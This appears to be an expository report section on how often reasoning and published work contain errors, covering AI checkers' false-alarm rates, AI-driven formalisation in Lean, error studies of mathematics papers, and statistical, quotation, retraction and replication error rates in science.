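A checker that flags almost everything has little value. Suppose 20% of articles have a serious flaw, and a model flags all of those and 98% of the sound articles. A flag then raises the chance that an article has a serious flaw only from 20% to 20.3%.

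### The cost of formalisation by late 2026

Until recently, formalising a major proof took a team of specialists. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that it can take months or even years. The same article says that an AI system, Gauss, was given only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions and turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean code.

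Costs have fallen quickly. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports AI costs of about $140 for each of two formalisations of roughly 2,000 lines. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), 30,000 AI agents formalised a textbook of more than 500 pages within a week, for no more than the estimated salaries of human experts. This was the combinatorics textbook in which Meek and colleagues' judge found 18% of statements unfaithful.

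The largest project so far is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and produced about six billion tokens (short pieces of text). At the Isabelle experiments' price of $25 per million output tokens, this would cost about $150,000, not counting the text the model had to read. A program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib.

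Human review has not become easier at the same rate. *EconCSLib* (2026) covers 24 papers in economics and computer science, but it reports that the "expensive" human check of the statements had yet to happen. The statement of a theorem like Fermat's is easy to check because it is short and uses familiar concepts. An engineering theorem may depend on dozens of new definitions, and someone who understands the system has to read them all.

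### Crediting each tool with the errors it removes

| Type of error | Proof assistant | AI model | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, algebra or deduction | Removes nearly all | Finds some | An independent checker |
| Formal statement differs from the intended one | Does not detect it | Finds many | A person who reads the statement and definitions |
| Number copied wrongly from a source | Does not detect it | May find it if given the source | A second person who copies the data separately |
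| Wrong formula or missing load | Does not detect it | Finds some | A separate analysis from the original requirements |
| Wrong material strength or faulty data | Does not detect it | Rarely finds it | A measurement or test |

To decide how much credit a particular piece of work deserves, a reviewer can take these steps:

1. Compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the original claim. An English summary by the AI system that wrote the formal version is no substitute, because it may repeat the same misunderstanding.
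2. Build the proof again with an up-to-date version of Lean, list its axioms, and run an independent checker. *ProofVMM* (2026) attributes similar criteria to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. If the proof passes, treat errors of deduction as removed.
3. List everything the theorem assumes about the world, and find a measurement, a test or a qualified person to support each item.
4. Plant errors in similar work to measure an AI model's detection rate, and run it on clean work to measure false alarms. Credit it only with the kinds of error it found, and repeat the test when the model or its instructions change.
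5. Do not treat two AI models as independent. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

The version of the pressure vessel calculation that sorts the steps by type starts with 1.36 errors on average, including 0.4 in arithmetic and 0.6 in formulas. Suppose half of the formula errors are faulty algebra and half are wrong choices of formula (an invented split). A proof assistant would remove the arithmetic and algebra errors, leaving 0.66 errors on average.

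But formalisation adds errors too. If the result depends on five formal statements, each with a 5% chance of being unfaithful to the requirements, the average number of errors rises by 0.25, to 0.91. A person who compares those statements with the requirements and finds 60% of the discrepancies would reduce the average to 0.76. Most of the remaining errors are wrong formulas, miscopied numbers and missing loads. Further proof checking would not find these, but a separate analysis or a pressure test on the finished vessel might.

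## Error rates in published mathematics

Published mathematics is a good test of how reliable careful reasoning can be, because a proof depends on reasoning alone, rather than on instruments or sampled data, and referees normally read it before publication. The data are limited, but in the best-known sample a third of the papers had a serious error and about one in eight had a false result.

### George Bergman's 84 reviews

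George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews of published journal papers for *Mathematical Reviews*, and unlike most reviewers he read the papers carefully. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022), in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, counted how many of these reviews reported a serious error. To exclude typos, Lamport counted a false statement in a theorem or proof only if the author had believed it.

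| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a serious error | 17 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| Reported an incorrect result | 8 (16%) | 11 (13%) |

In two of the first eight papers with incorrect results, the theorems were wrong because they relied on other papers Bergman had also found incorrect.

The sample is so small that, even if it were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 44% for serious errors and from 7% to 22% for incorrect results. It was not random, since one person reviewed all the papers, all in his own area of algebra. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields would be very different, but has no data on them.

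Lamport also had to judge what each author believed to tell an error from a typo. He counted 17 errors in the first 51 reviews on two occasions about 25 years apart, which he found reassuring. However, the second time he couldn't decide about one review and classified it as error-free to make the totals match.

In a few talks over ten years, Lamport said that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised for the mistake and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

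Both counts are probably too low for these papers, because even a careful reader misses some errors. If Bergman noticed a serious error in 60% of the papers that had one, the true share would be about 56%. When he found a faulty proof, he may not always have been able to tell whether the theorem was also false.

A rate of one in three is not surprising for long arguments. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a material error, the rate invented for the pressure vessel example, a 400-step proof would have a 33% chance of containing at least one, though the exact match is a coincidence.

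### An AI survey of tens of thousands of papers

The results of a much larger survey are hard to interpret. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, used an AI system to look for errors in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before a journal has accepted it. The system compared each paper's argument with its own and gave a verdict, such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong".

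| Field | Papers | Share with errors, according to the system |
|---|---|---|
| History and overview | 403 | 13.6% |
| Dynamical systems | 20,666 | 11.4% |
| Numerical analysis | 23,761 | 9.6% |
| Category theory | 3,720 | 6.1% |
| Geometric topology | 446 | 3.6% |

Rivin's figures are inconsistent. The total number of papers is over 37,000 in the abstract and over 65,000 in the conclusion, but the table adds up to about 49,000. The discussion still gives an error rate of 0% for category theory, a figure from an earlier version in which Rivin had analysed only 93 papers in the field. That version also gave a rate of 6.5% for geometric topology, based on 13,209 papers.

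A more serious problem is that Rivin does not report how often the system flags a correct paper, and some of the examples are not encouraging. The system found errors in seven papers by the 18th-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but its verdict on four of them was "both wrong", and on another it was that Euler's paper was incomplete. The objection to one paper relies on the gaps between the exponents 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on being unlimited in size, but every gap is 1 or 2.

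If the system flags a share r of all papers, detects a share d of the papers with errors, and flags a share f of the sound ones, the share that really have errors is

(r − f) / (d − f).

Rivin's overall flag rate is about 10%. If the system detects half of the papers with errors and never flags a sound one, 20% of papers have errors. At the same detection rate, that figure falls to 11% if the system flags 5% of sound papers, and to zero if it flags 10% of them. A false-alarm rate of 10% would be low compared with the models that Thelwall tested, which flagged clear errors in most articles.

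The differences between fields are equally uncertain, because the system may handle some fields better than others. Rivin suspects that category theory is easier for it. The results also depend on what a system counts as an error. For example, *To Err Is Human* (2025), a similar survey of machine-learning papers, flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) includes a test set of 100 mathematics papers from arXiv with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. Researchers could use it to measure the detection rate of Rivin's system. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because a flag that matches no known error may mark an undiscovered one. Until somebody measures both rates, Rivin's survey is only weak evidence of how common errors are.

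### What mathematicians estimate

Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers it reviewed were true, but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". The remark is third-hand, since Gwern's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* takes it from the mathematician Richard Hamming. Gwern also mentions a mathematician friend of Anders Sandberg who thought that about 1% of papers or fewer were seriously flawed.

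These estimates differ by a factor of 50 or more. The two mathematicians may have had different kinds of flaw in mind, and neither estimate seems to be based on a count. Bergman's reviews are much closer to Boas's estimate, particularly after allowing for errors that Bergman missed.

Some researchers have listed the errors in their own papers. According to Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be*, Vladimir Voevodsky found two in about 60 papers. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls admitting four substantive errors, none of which affected a paper's main message. Such lists are minimums because they count only reported errors. Voevodsky thought readers hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and the argument resembles ones they know to be correct.

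### Wrong proofs and false theorems

Gwern distinguishes wrong proofs of true theorems from proofs of false theorems, which leave readers with false beliefs that other people may build on. Gwern concludes from a large collection of anecdotes that published proofs are often wrong but the results are usually right.

The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota told an anecdote about David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early 20th century. German editors who planned to publish Hilbert's collected papers found them full of errors, some serious, and hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. She fixed all but one of the papers without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a paper from Hilbert's old age in which he claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that mathematicians later showed could be neither proved nor disproved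 from the standard axioms.

Hilbert's work is good evidence that a brilliant mathematician can be careless about proofs and still be right about theorems. It is weaker evidence about ordinary papers, because many people studied and used Hilbert's work and would probably have noticed a badly wrong theorem before the editors did.

In Bergman's reviews, 11 of the 28 papers with serious errors (39%) had incorrect results. Most results in the whole sample may well be true, as Boas thought, but a serious error in one of these papers was a strong reason to doubt its conclusion.

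A false theorem can also go undetected for a long time. In 1908, Josip Plemelj published an apparent solution to one of Hilbert's problems. He died in 1967 still believing it, and Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989. Until someone finds a counterexample, a bad proof alone doesn't show whether the theorem is false. People who assume that such theorems are true will therefore overestimate how often results survive errors in their proofs.

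### Why results survive bad proofs

Mathematicians usually have reasons to believe a theorem besides its proof. They test special cases, compare it with similar results and notice if it conflicts with something they know. They also tend to try to prove statements that already seem likely to be true. If 90% of the statements they tried to prove were true, 90% of the theorems would be true even if every proof were worthless.

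Another explanation is that some "wrong" proofs fail only by a stricter standard that came later. For more than a century, mathematicians did calculus with infinitely small quantities that they sometimes treated as zero and sometimes didn't. Strictly speaking, this was inconsistent, but later mathematicians gave calculus a rigorous foundation and recovered the results, sometimes with important qualifications.

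The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, quoted on John D. Cook's blog, thinks errors do little harm because most papers are "leaves" that nobody uses to prove anything else. The results that people use repeatedly are mostly lemmas with proofs that are easy to follow once known. Cook adds that papers others build on get more scrutiny and are more likely to be correct. This explains why errors rarely spread, but the leaves themselves may still be false without anyone noticing.

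The mathematician David Bessis discusses a theorem that others relied on for 40 years before it turned out to be false. He would have expected the damage to spread widely, and he credits human intuition with keeping mathematics from collapsing. He suspects that algorithms built only to produce as many results as possible would not have survived such an error. Intuition may well have helped, but perhaps most later work also never used the theorem in a case where it fails.

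### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is a useful test of mathematicians' intuition because so many people tried to prove it. It concerns maps that take a list of complex numbers to another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that a map with a constant, non-zero determinant never sends two points to the same place, however far apart they are, and has an inverse of the same kind.

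According to accounts that Gwern quotes, some mathematicians at first treated the Jacobian conjecture as a theorem. Segre published three wrong proofs, and Claude Chevalley accepted a wrong proof in a review. In the 1960s, Vitushkin exposed a flaw in all the proofs known at the time. He constructed a non-polynomial map that had no inverse, even though its determinant was never zero. People still posted three to five false proofs a year on arXiv.

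On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he found with the AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check the three points by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle almost immediately (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Gao then constructed counterexamples in every higher dimension (*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater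 than two*, 2026).

The conjecture is true in one dimension, still open in two, and false in general, so every supposed proof for all dimensions reached a false conclusion. The supposed proofs for two dimensions were also wrong, but their conclusion may still be true.

Intuition was a poor guide here. Tao points out that more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, far more than the number one can freely choose, so the example looks like a miracle. (Tao's post gives the number of coefficients as 1,299, but the formula beside it gives 1,329. The error does not affect the argument.) Such arguments are a reasonable guide to what is likely, but this one was misleading. Checking worked better than intuition. Despite all the false proofs, mathematicians had long recognised that the conjecture was open.

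### Errors that formalisation has exposed

To translate a theorem for a proof assistant such as Lean, people have to state every condition. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating into Lean the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics.

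Nine of the 50 papers had slips in their published statements. In seven of these (14% of the 50), an AI audit found that a main theorem was false as written because of missing assumptions. For example, one theorem omits the requirement that a set be non-empty, and another fails when a certain number n is 2. Almost all the slips were trivial, and experts would have understood the intended meaning, so they were not material errors in the mathematics.

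Browning and colleagues reviewed all 50 of their translations by hand, but the AI audit still found errors in 11 of them (22%). Careful human review of a formal statement is not enough to catch every error.

The project also provides some of the best evidence that published theorems are true. By 2 October 2026, Lean had accepted other teams' proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, so at most ten of the corrected theorems are false, and quite possibly none are. The 50 papers are not typical, since they come from a top journal and Browning and colleagues mostly chose theorems that were easy to state in Lean. The new proofs may also differ from the published ones, so they do not show that the published proofs were sound.

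Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found a more serious error in theoretical physics: the main theorem on stability in a widely cited 2006 paper is false. The 2006 paper concerns a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics that has two Higgs doublets instead of one. The model is stable only if its potential energy has a lower limit.

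The 2006 paper gives a test for this, which amounts to checking each direction in the space of possible field values separately. At distance K in a given direction, the energy is

K × J₂ + K² × J₄,

where J₂ and J₄ depend on the direction. If J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, the lowest energy in that direction is −J₂² / (4J₄). The test requires only that every direction has some lowest energy.

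Tooby-Smith's counterexample passes the test, but its energy has no lower limit. An angle t describes some of its directions, with J₂ = −sin t and J₄ = (1 − cos t)². The lowest energy is about −100 when t is 0.1 and about −10,000 when t is 0.01, and it keeps falling as t approaches zero. The energy therefore has a lower limit in each direction, but no single limit holds for all directions. The invented theorem about the vessel wall involves the same confusion between separate limits and a shared one.

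Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because it concerns only borderline cases and many physicists use just part of the potential when they test for stability, but the theorem had stood for 20 years. He had chosen the paper because he expected it to be easy to formalise and probably correct, and it was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalise. A single case can't establish an error rate, but this one is more worrying than it would be if he had chosen the paper because it looked suspicious.

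### Errors in experts' own solutions

Experts also make errors in problems much smaller than a research paper. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer from the expert who contributed it. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. When they tested the AI model GPT-6 Astra, they first marked several of its answers wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected answer matched the model's. In the final count, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems.

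Chandra and colleagues do not say how many solutions were wrong. If "several" means three to five, 6% to 10% were wrong. This is probably a minimum, because an expert has little reason to recheck a solution when the model gives the same answer.

Other collections of physics problems have had far more errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), reviewers found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in one expert-written test. They also attributed 86 failures on another test, which had 202 questions, to faults in the test itself. Some of these faults may be unclear wording rather than wrong physics.

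These solutions may not have had the scrutiny that a published paper gets, so they are more like the engineer's calculation before a colleague checks it. They also show the value of a second answer worked out independently, since the experts found their errors only after a different answer prompted them to look.

### Does the sense for truth carry over to risk analysis?

In a response that Gwern quotes, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, suspects that mathematicians' feel for truth works only in their own field, where they have trained it through experience. He sees no similar "nose for truth" in risk assessment, perhaps because the subject is messy and draws on many disciplines.

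His doubt fits the earlier evidence that experts need regular feedback to become well calibrated. A mathematician can often test a suspicious theorem on a few small cases within hours, but an engineer has no similarly quick test for a very small chance of failure.

Cryptography is an intermediate case, because researchers use proofs to support claims about the security of real systems. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein keeps a list of failed proofs. One entry concerns XCB, an encryption method whose uses include protecting data on disks. XCB turned out to lack a security property it was supposed to have, and the false conclusion mattered to people who relied on the system. A list of failures cannot show how common they are.

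Skill in mathematics may not help someone judge the physical assumptions in a risk estimate. Hamming recalled checking a calculation of the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. He reported that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he could not vouch for the formulas for the behavior of oxygen and nitrogen, since nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The man who had requested the check replied that he had wanted Hamming to check only the arithmetic.

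The share of papers with serious errors, about a third in Bergman's reviews, is therefore more relevant to a safety argument than the 13% with incorrect results. The 13% figure is lower partly because mathematicians have evidence for their theorems besides the proofs. An engineer should allow for such evidence only where it exists, for example if other vessels of the same design have survived tests at well above the working pressure.

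## Error rates in published science

Estimates of how often published science is wrong vary widely because they measure different things. In psychology papers, about one in ten statistical results is internally inconsistent. Journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand, but about half of social science findings are not reproduced when other researchers repeat the study.

| Question | What researchers measure | Typical result |
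|---|---|---|
| Is this printed result free of slips? | Statistics that disagree with each other | About 10% of results are wrong |
| Does the cited source support the claim? | Quotations compared with their sources | About 8% are seriously wrong |
| Has the journal withdrawn the paper? | Retractions | About 0.2% of papers or fewer |
| Does the same analysis of the same data give the same answer? | Reproductions | About 74% do, at least approximately |
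| Do new data support the finding? | Replications | About half do |
| Is the true value within the stated uncertainty? | Repeated measurements | Large misses are far more common than the stated uncertainties imply |

An engineer who copies one number from a paper should look at the first two rows, and one whose design depends on a paper's main conclusion should look at the fifth. The retraction rate is the least useful of these figures for judging whether a paper is right, though it is the easiest to find.

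### Statistical results that don't add up

Many papers report a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Papers often also report the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which depend on the amount of data. A reader can recalculate the p-value from these without seeing the data.

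García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004), in *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, checked whether the p-values in papers published in 2001 matched their test statistics. They found that 21 of 181 results in *Nature* (11.6%) and 7 of 63 in the *British Medical Journal* (11.1%) were wrong by more than rounding could explain. One paper gave a p-value of 0.014 where the other numbers implied 0.0014. Only one of the 27 errors they could assess changed whether a result was significant at the 0.05 level.

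Their article also contains errors. A critic noticed in 2006 that its separate analysis of final digits used the wrong statistical model, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* recounts. The article also says that the median discrepancy in the p-values was 38%, but only 12% of discrepancies were larger than 10%. These figures cannot both be true, and "10%" was probably meant to be "a factor of ten". Neither error affects the count of wrong results.

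The program statcheck has since made much larger surveys possible. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used it on eight psychology journals, where it could read 258,105 results in 16,695 articles.

| | Any inconsistency | Inconsistency that changes whether the result is significant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of results | 9.7% | 1.4% |
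| Share of articles with at least one | 49.6% | 12.9% |

Statcheck's rate for inconsistencies that change significance is more reliable than its rate for all inconsistencies. Nuijten and colleagues compared the program with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. Statcheck found that 7.2% of results were inconsistent, while the manual check found 4.3%. Much of the gap came from results printed as "p = .000", which statcheck counts as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero. For inconsistencies that change significance, the rates were almost the same (1.0% for statcheck and 0.9% for the manual check).

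These rates fit the earlier evidence on slips fairly well. Each result contains three or four numbers that somebody copies or rounds, so an error rate of 4% to 10% per result implies roughly 1% to 3% per number. That is somewhat higher than the rates for simple copying, but close to those for arithmetic.

The errors also seem to cluster. The articles averaged about 15 readable results each. If every article had that many and errors were independent, about 79% would have at least one inconsistency, and 19% would have one that changes significance. The actual shares were 50% and 13%. Part of the difference arises because the number of results varies widely between articles, but some researchers are probably also more careful than others.

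Of the results reported as significant, 1.56% were actually non-significant, while 0.97% of those reported as non-significant were actually significant. Random slips alone should make results look weaker as often as they make them look stronger. Some researchers may round p-values down on purpose, and others may not double-check a result they were hoping for. Journals could also produce this pattern without any bias among researchers, if they are more likely to accept papers whose slips happen to create a significant result.

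Statcheck doesn't distinguish a paper's main result from a minor one, so an error that changes significance may not affect the paper's conclusion. The share of articles with a wrong conclusion could therefore be lower than 12.9%. It could also be higher, because statcheck can't detect a badly designed experiment or a mistake in the data. Rates also vary by field. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* used statcheck and found an inconsistency in 38.7% of articles.

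### Quotations that misrepresent their sources

Researchers often misdescribe the papers they cite. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 quotations (claims attributed to a source, usually paraphrased) with their sources. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and that 8.0% are seriously wrong, meaning that the source does not support the claim at all.

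One of the studies gives examples of each kind. In a minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Other papers stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but cited sources that never mention the syndrome.

Baethge and Jergas's newer review puts the share of inaccurate quotations in medical journal articles at 16.9%, though individual studies vary widely and a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had put it at 25.4%. Papers often quote the same source more than once, and the newer review adjusts for this when a study reports only the number of sources. The same adjustment lowers the estimate from the older studies to 17.0%, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Baethge and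 Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s.

Errors accumulate when papers quote other papers. If an engineer takes a fact from a handbook that took it from a review that took it from an experiment, it could be misreported at any of three steps. If each step has an 8% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one is about 22%. Taking the fact directly from the original experiment removes two of the three steps.

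AI models have added a new kind of error, references to papers that don't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to databases of real publications. Some references had always failed to match, mostly because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues counted only the increase since AI models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

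By August 2025, invented references made up between 0.2% and 0.4% of all references in three of the collections and 1.9% in the fourth, which covers social science and law. They are still much rarer than serious misquotations and much easier to catch, since anyone can look up a title, but journals miss most of them. Zhao and colleagues traced biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references were still there.

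### Objective mistakes in 2,500 AI papers

Statcheck and quotation studies each look for one type of error. *To Err Is Human*, from December 2025, used GPT-5 to look for any objective mistake, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. It covered 2,500 randomly chosen papers published between 2018 and 2025 at two leading AI conferences and in a journal.

The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and 54% of them were in mathematics or formulas. It marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive in 24% of papers at the ICLR conference, 31% at the NeurIPS conference and 36% in the journal TMLR.

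Unlike the AI survey of mathematics papers, this one measured the checker's accuracy. The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates apply to the whole sample, the true average is about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper.

That adjustment is rough. All 316 flags came from 60 papers in which the system had already reported a substantive mistake, and the share of correct flags may well be lower in papers with fewer mistakes. The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

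Most of the mistakes do not overturn a result. Many are slips in the write-up, such as a reference to the wrong equation. In one paper, the text says that an optimisation procedure ran for 500 steps and a table says 1,000. If the program that produced the results was correct, a misprint in the paper's description of it changes nothing. Other mistakes are easy to repair. One proof used an equals sign where it needed "less than or equal to", and the theorem held once this was corrected. The system proposed correct fixes for 157 of 240 confirmed mistakes, or 65%. (The abstract gives 75.8%, which is the share of the 207 proposed fixes that were correct.)

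The definition of "substantive" is also broad, since it includes anything that could confuse a typical reader. One paper overstated the size of a public dataset a hundredfold. The reviewers counted this as substantive because it could mislead people, but the error need not affect the paper's findings.

Some of the mistakes were material. One paper treated a policy that always picks a single action as if it spread its choices smoothly over a range, which invalidated three of its four main theoretical results. Another stated a false theorem, and a reviewer constructed a counterexample from graphs with only two nodes. The survey does not count material errors separately, but the share of papers with one must be below the share with a substantive error, unless the system misses many of the worst errors.

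The average number of mistakes that an error-checking system flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could explain some of the increase, but the average also rose when the system read only the first ten pages of each paper.

### Why the retraction rate is a floor

Retractions undercount errors because journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody has noticed. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* adds that the retraction rate depends both on how much flawed work journals publish and on how much of it people detect and act on. If more scrutiny raises the rate, a field with many retractions may be more reliable than one with few.

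Most reported problems do not lead to a correction. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had criticised on the website PubPeer, of which only 21.5% were corrected. Some of the criticisms were presumably wrong or trivial, but that is unlikely to explain all the uncorrected publications.

*How Many Scientific Papers Should Be Retracted?* (2007), by Murat Cokol and colleagues, is the source of the statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite. Journals had retracted 596 of the roughly 9.4 million articles in the medical database MEDLINE, or 0.006%, and the rate was higher in prestigious journals. The model adjusts for uneven scrutiny by assuming that flawed papers are more likely to be discovered in journals that more people read. Under the model, if all journals received equal scrutiny, between about 10,000 and 100,000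 of the articles would have been retracted, or 0.1% to 1%.

The adjustment is sensible, but its accuracy depends on why prestigious journals retract more papers. If these journals also attract more fraud or more surprising claims that turn out to be wrong, the model overestimates the number of flawed papers elsewhere. But even leading journals miss errors, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction, which makes the estimate too low. The second effect is probably larger, so 0.1% to 1% is closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

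Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, about twice as many as in 2020. Richard Van Noorden estimated in *Nature* that year that the retraction rate had passed 0.2% for papers published in 2022, more than three times the rate of a decade earlier. However, more than 8,000 of the retractions in 2023 came from a single publisher, Hindawi.

Specialties can have much lower rates. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* found 292 retractions among 679,874 papers from 2014 to 2024, or 0.043%. (The totals it gives for shorter periods add up to 777,591 papers, which would make the rate 0.038%.) Retraction rates for recent years will rise, because retractions often come years after publication.

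Although 0.2% is within the range that Cokol and colleagues predicted, it doesn't confirm their estimate of flawed papers, because much of the increase in retractions didn't come from honest error. Misconduct was the main cause of retractions even before the recent surge. Scientific American's *misconduct and not error is the source of most retracted papers* reports on a study of 2,047 retracted life-science papers, of which about 67% involved misconduct and about 21% involved error. The study's database contained more than 25 million articles, so journals had retracted fewer than 0.002% of them for honest error. The statcheck results make it hard to believe that serious honest errors are that rare.

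### The share of positive findings that are true

A paper can be free of misprints, quote its sources correctly and still reach a false conclusion because its data were misleading. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used a short calculation to argue that this happens often.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If their studies have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result when the hypothesis is true, they will confirm 80 of the 100 true hypotheses. They will also get significant results for 5% of the 900 false ones, which is 45. Of the 125 positive findings, 80 (64%) are true.

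In general, if t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, w is the power and α is the significance threshold, the share of positive findings that are true is

t × w / (t × w + (1 − t) × α).

This is the same formula that gives the share of an AI checker's flags that are right, with a significant result in place of a flag. Ioannidis writes the formula in terms of R, the number of true hypotheses for each false one:

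w × R / (w × R + α).

A positive finding is therefore more likely false than true whenever w × R is less than α.

Lower power reduces the share of positive findings that are true. With 20% power, only 20 of 65 positive findings (31%) would be true. Ioannidis also allows for bias, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. If bias turns 10% of the results that would otherwise have been negative into positive ones, the example with 80% power gains 2 true findings and 85.5 false ones, and the share that are true falls from 64% to 39%.

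| Situation (100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true) | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, no bias | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20% power, no bias | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 80% power, 10% bias | 82 | 130.5 | 39% |

The algebra in Ioannidis's argument is correct, so critics have focused on the inputs. In 2007, Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland replied that he had assumed his values for bias and for the share of true hypotheses, and that the word "most" in his title depends on those values. They also objected that his formula treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04. Both objections are right. Ioannidis's own estimates of the share of findings that are true range from 85% for large, well-run clinical trials to about 0.1% for heavily biased exploratory research that tests huge numbers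 of possibilities.

Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek (2014) tried to measure the share of false findings instead of assuming it. If a hypothesis is false, significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, but if it is true, they should bunch up near zero. Jager and Leek looked at the mix of these two patterns in 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals and estimated that only 14% of the findings were false. Ioannidis and others objected that researchers choose which p-values to put in an abstract. If they pick the smallest of several, the p-values for false findings will bunch up near zero too, and the estimate will be too low.

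Another objection is that few effects are exactly zero, so calling hypotheses "true" or "false" is too crude. A drug might have an effect too small to matter to any patient. This makes the formula less meaningful in the social sciences, where almost everything is slightly related to everything else. But the underlying problem remains, because a published effect can still be much too large or in the wrong direction.

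The formula can guide reform, as in genetics. If researchers test a million genetic variants, of which 100 affect a disease, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists now normally use a threshold of 5 in 100 million for such studies, which would produce an average of 0.05 false positives. The stricter threshold requires much larger samples to keep statistical power reasonable.

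### Repeating the analysis

Without realistic inputs, the formula can't show how much published research is false, so researchers have tried repeating large samples of it. The largest effort, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and covered papers in the social and behavioural sciences from 2009 to 2018. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises its results and separates three tests that people often confuse.

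Reproducibility means getting the same result by running the same analysis on the same data. This should always work unless somebody has made a mistake or left out a detail. For 143 papers, 54% of attempts reproduced the result precisely and 74% at least approximately. These figures rose to 77% and 91% when the original researchers had shared both their data and their code, and fell to 11% and 38% when the team attempting the reproduction had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many failures are therefore due to missing information rather than errors in the original paper. But with both data and code available, about one result in eleven still couldn't be reproduced even approximately.

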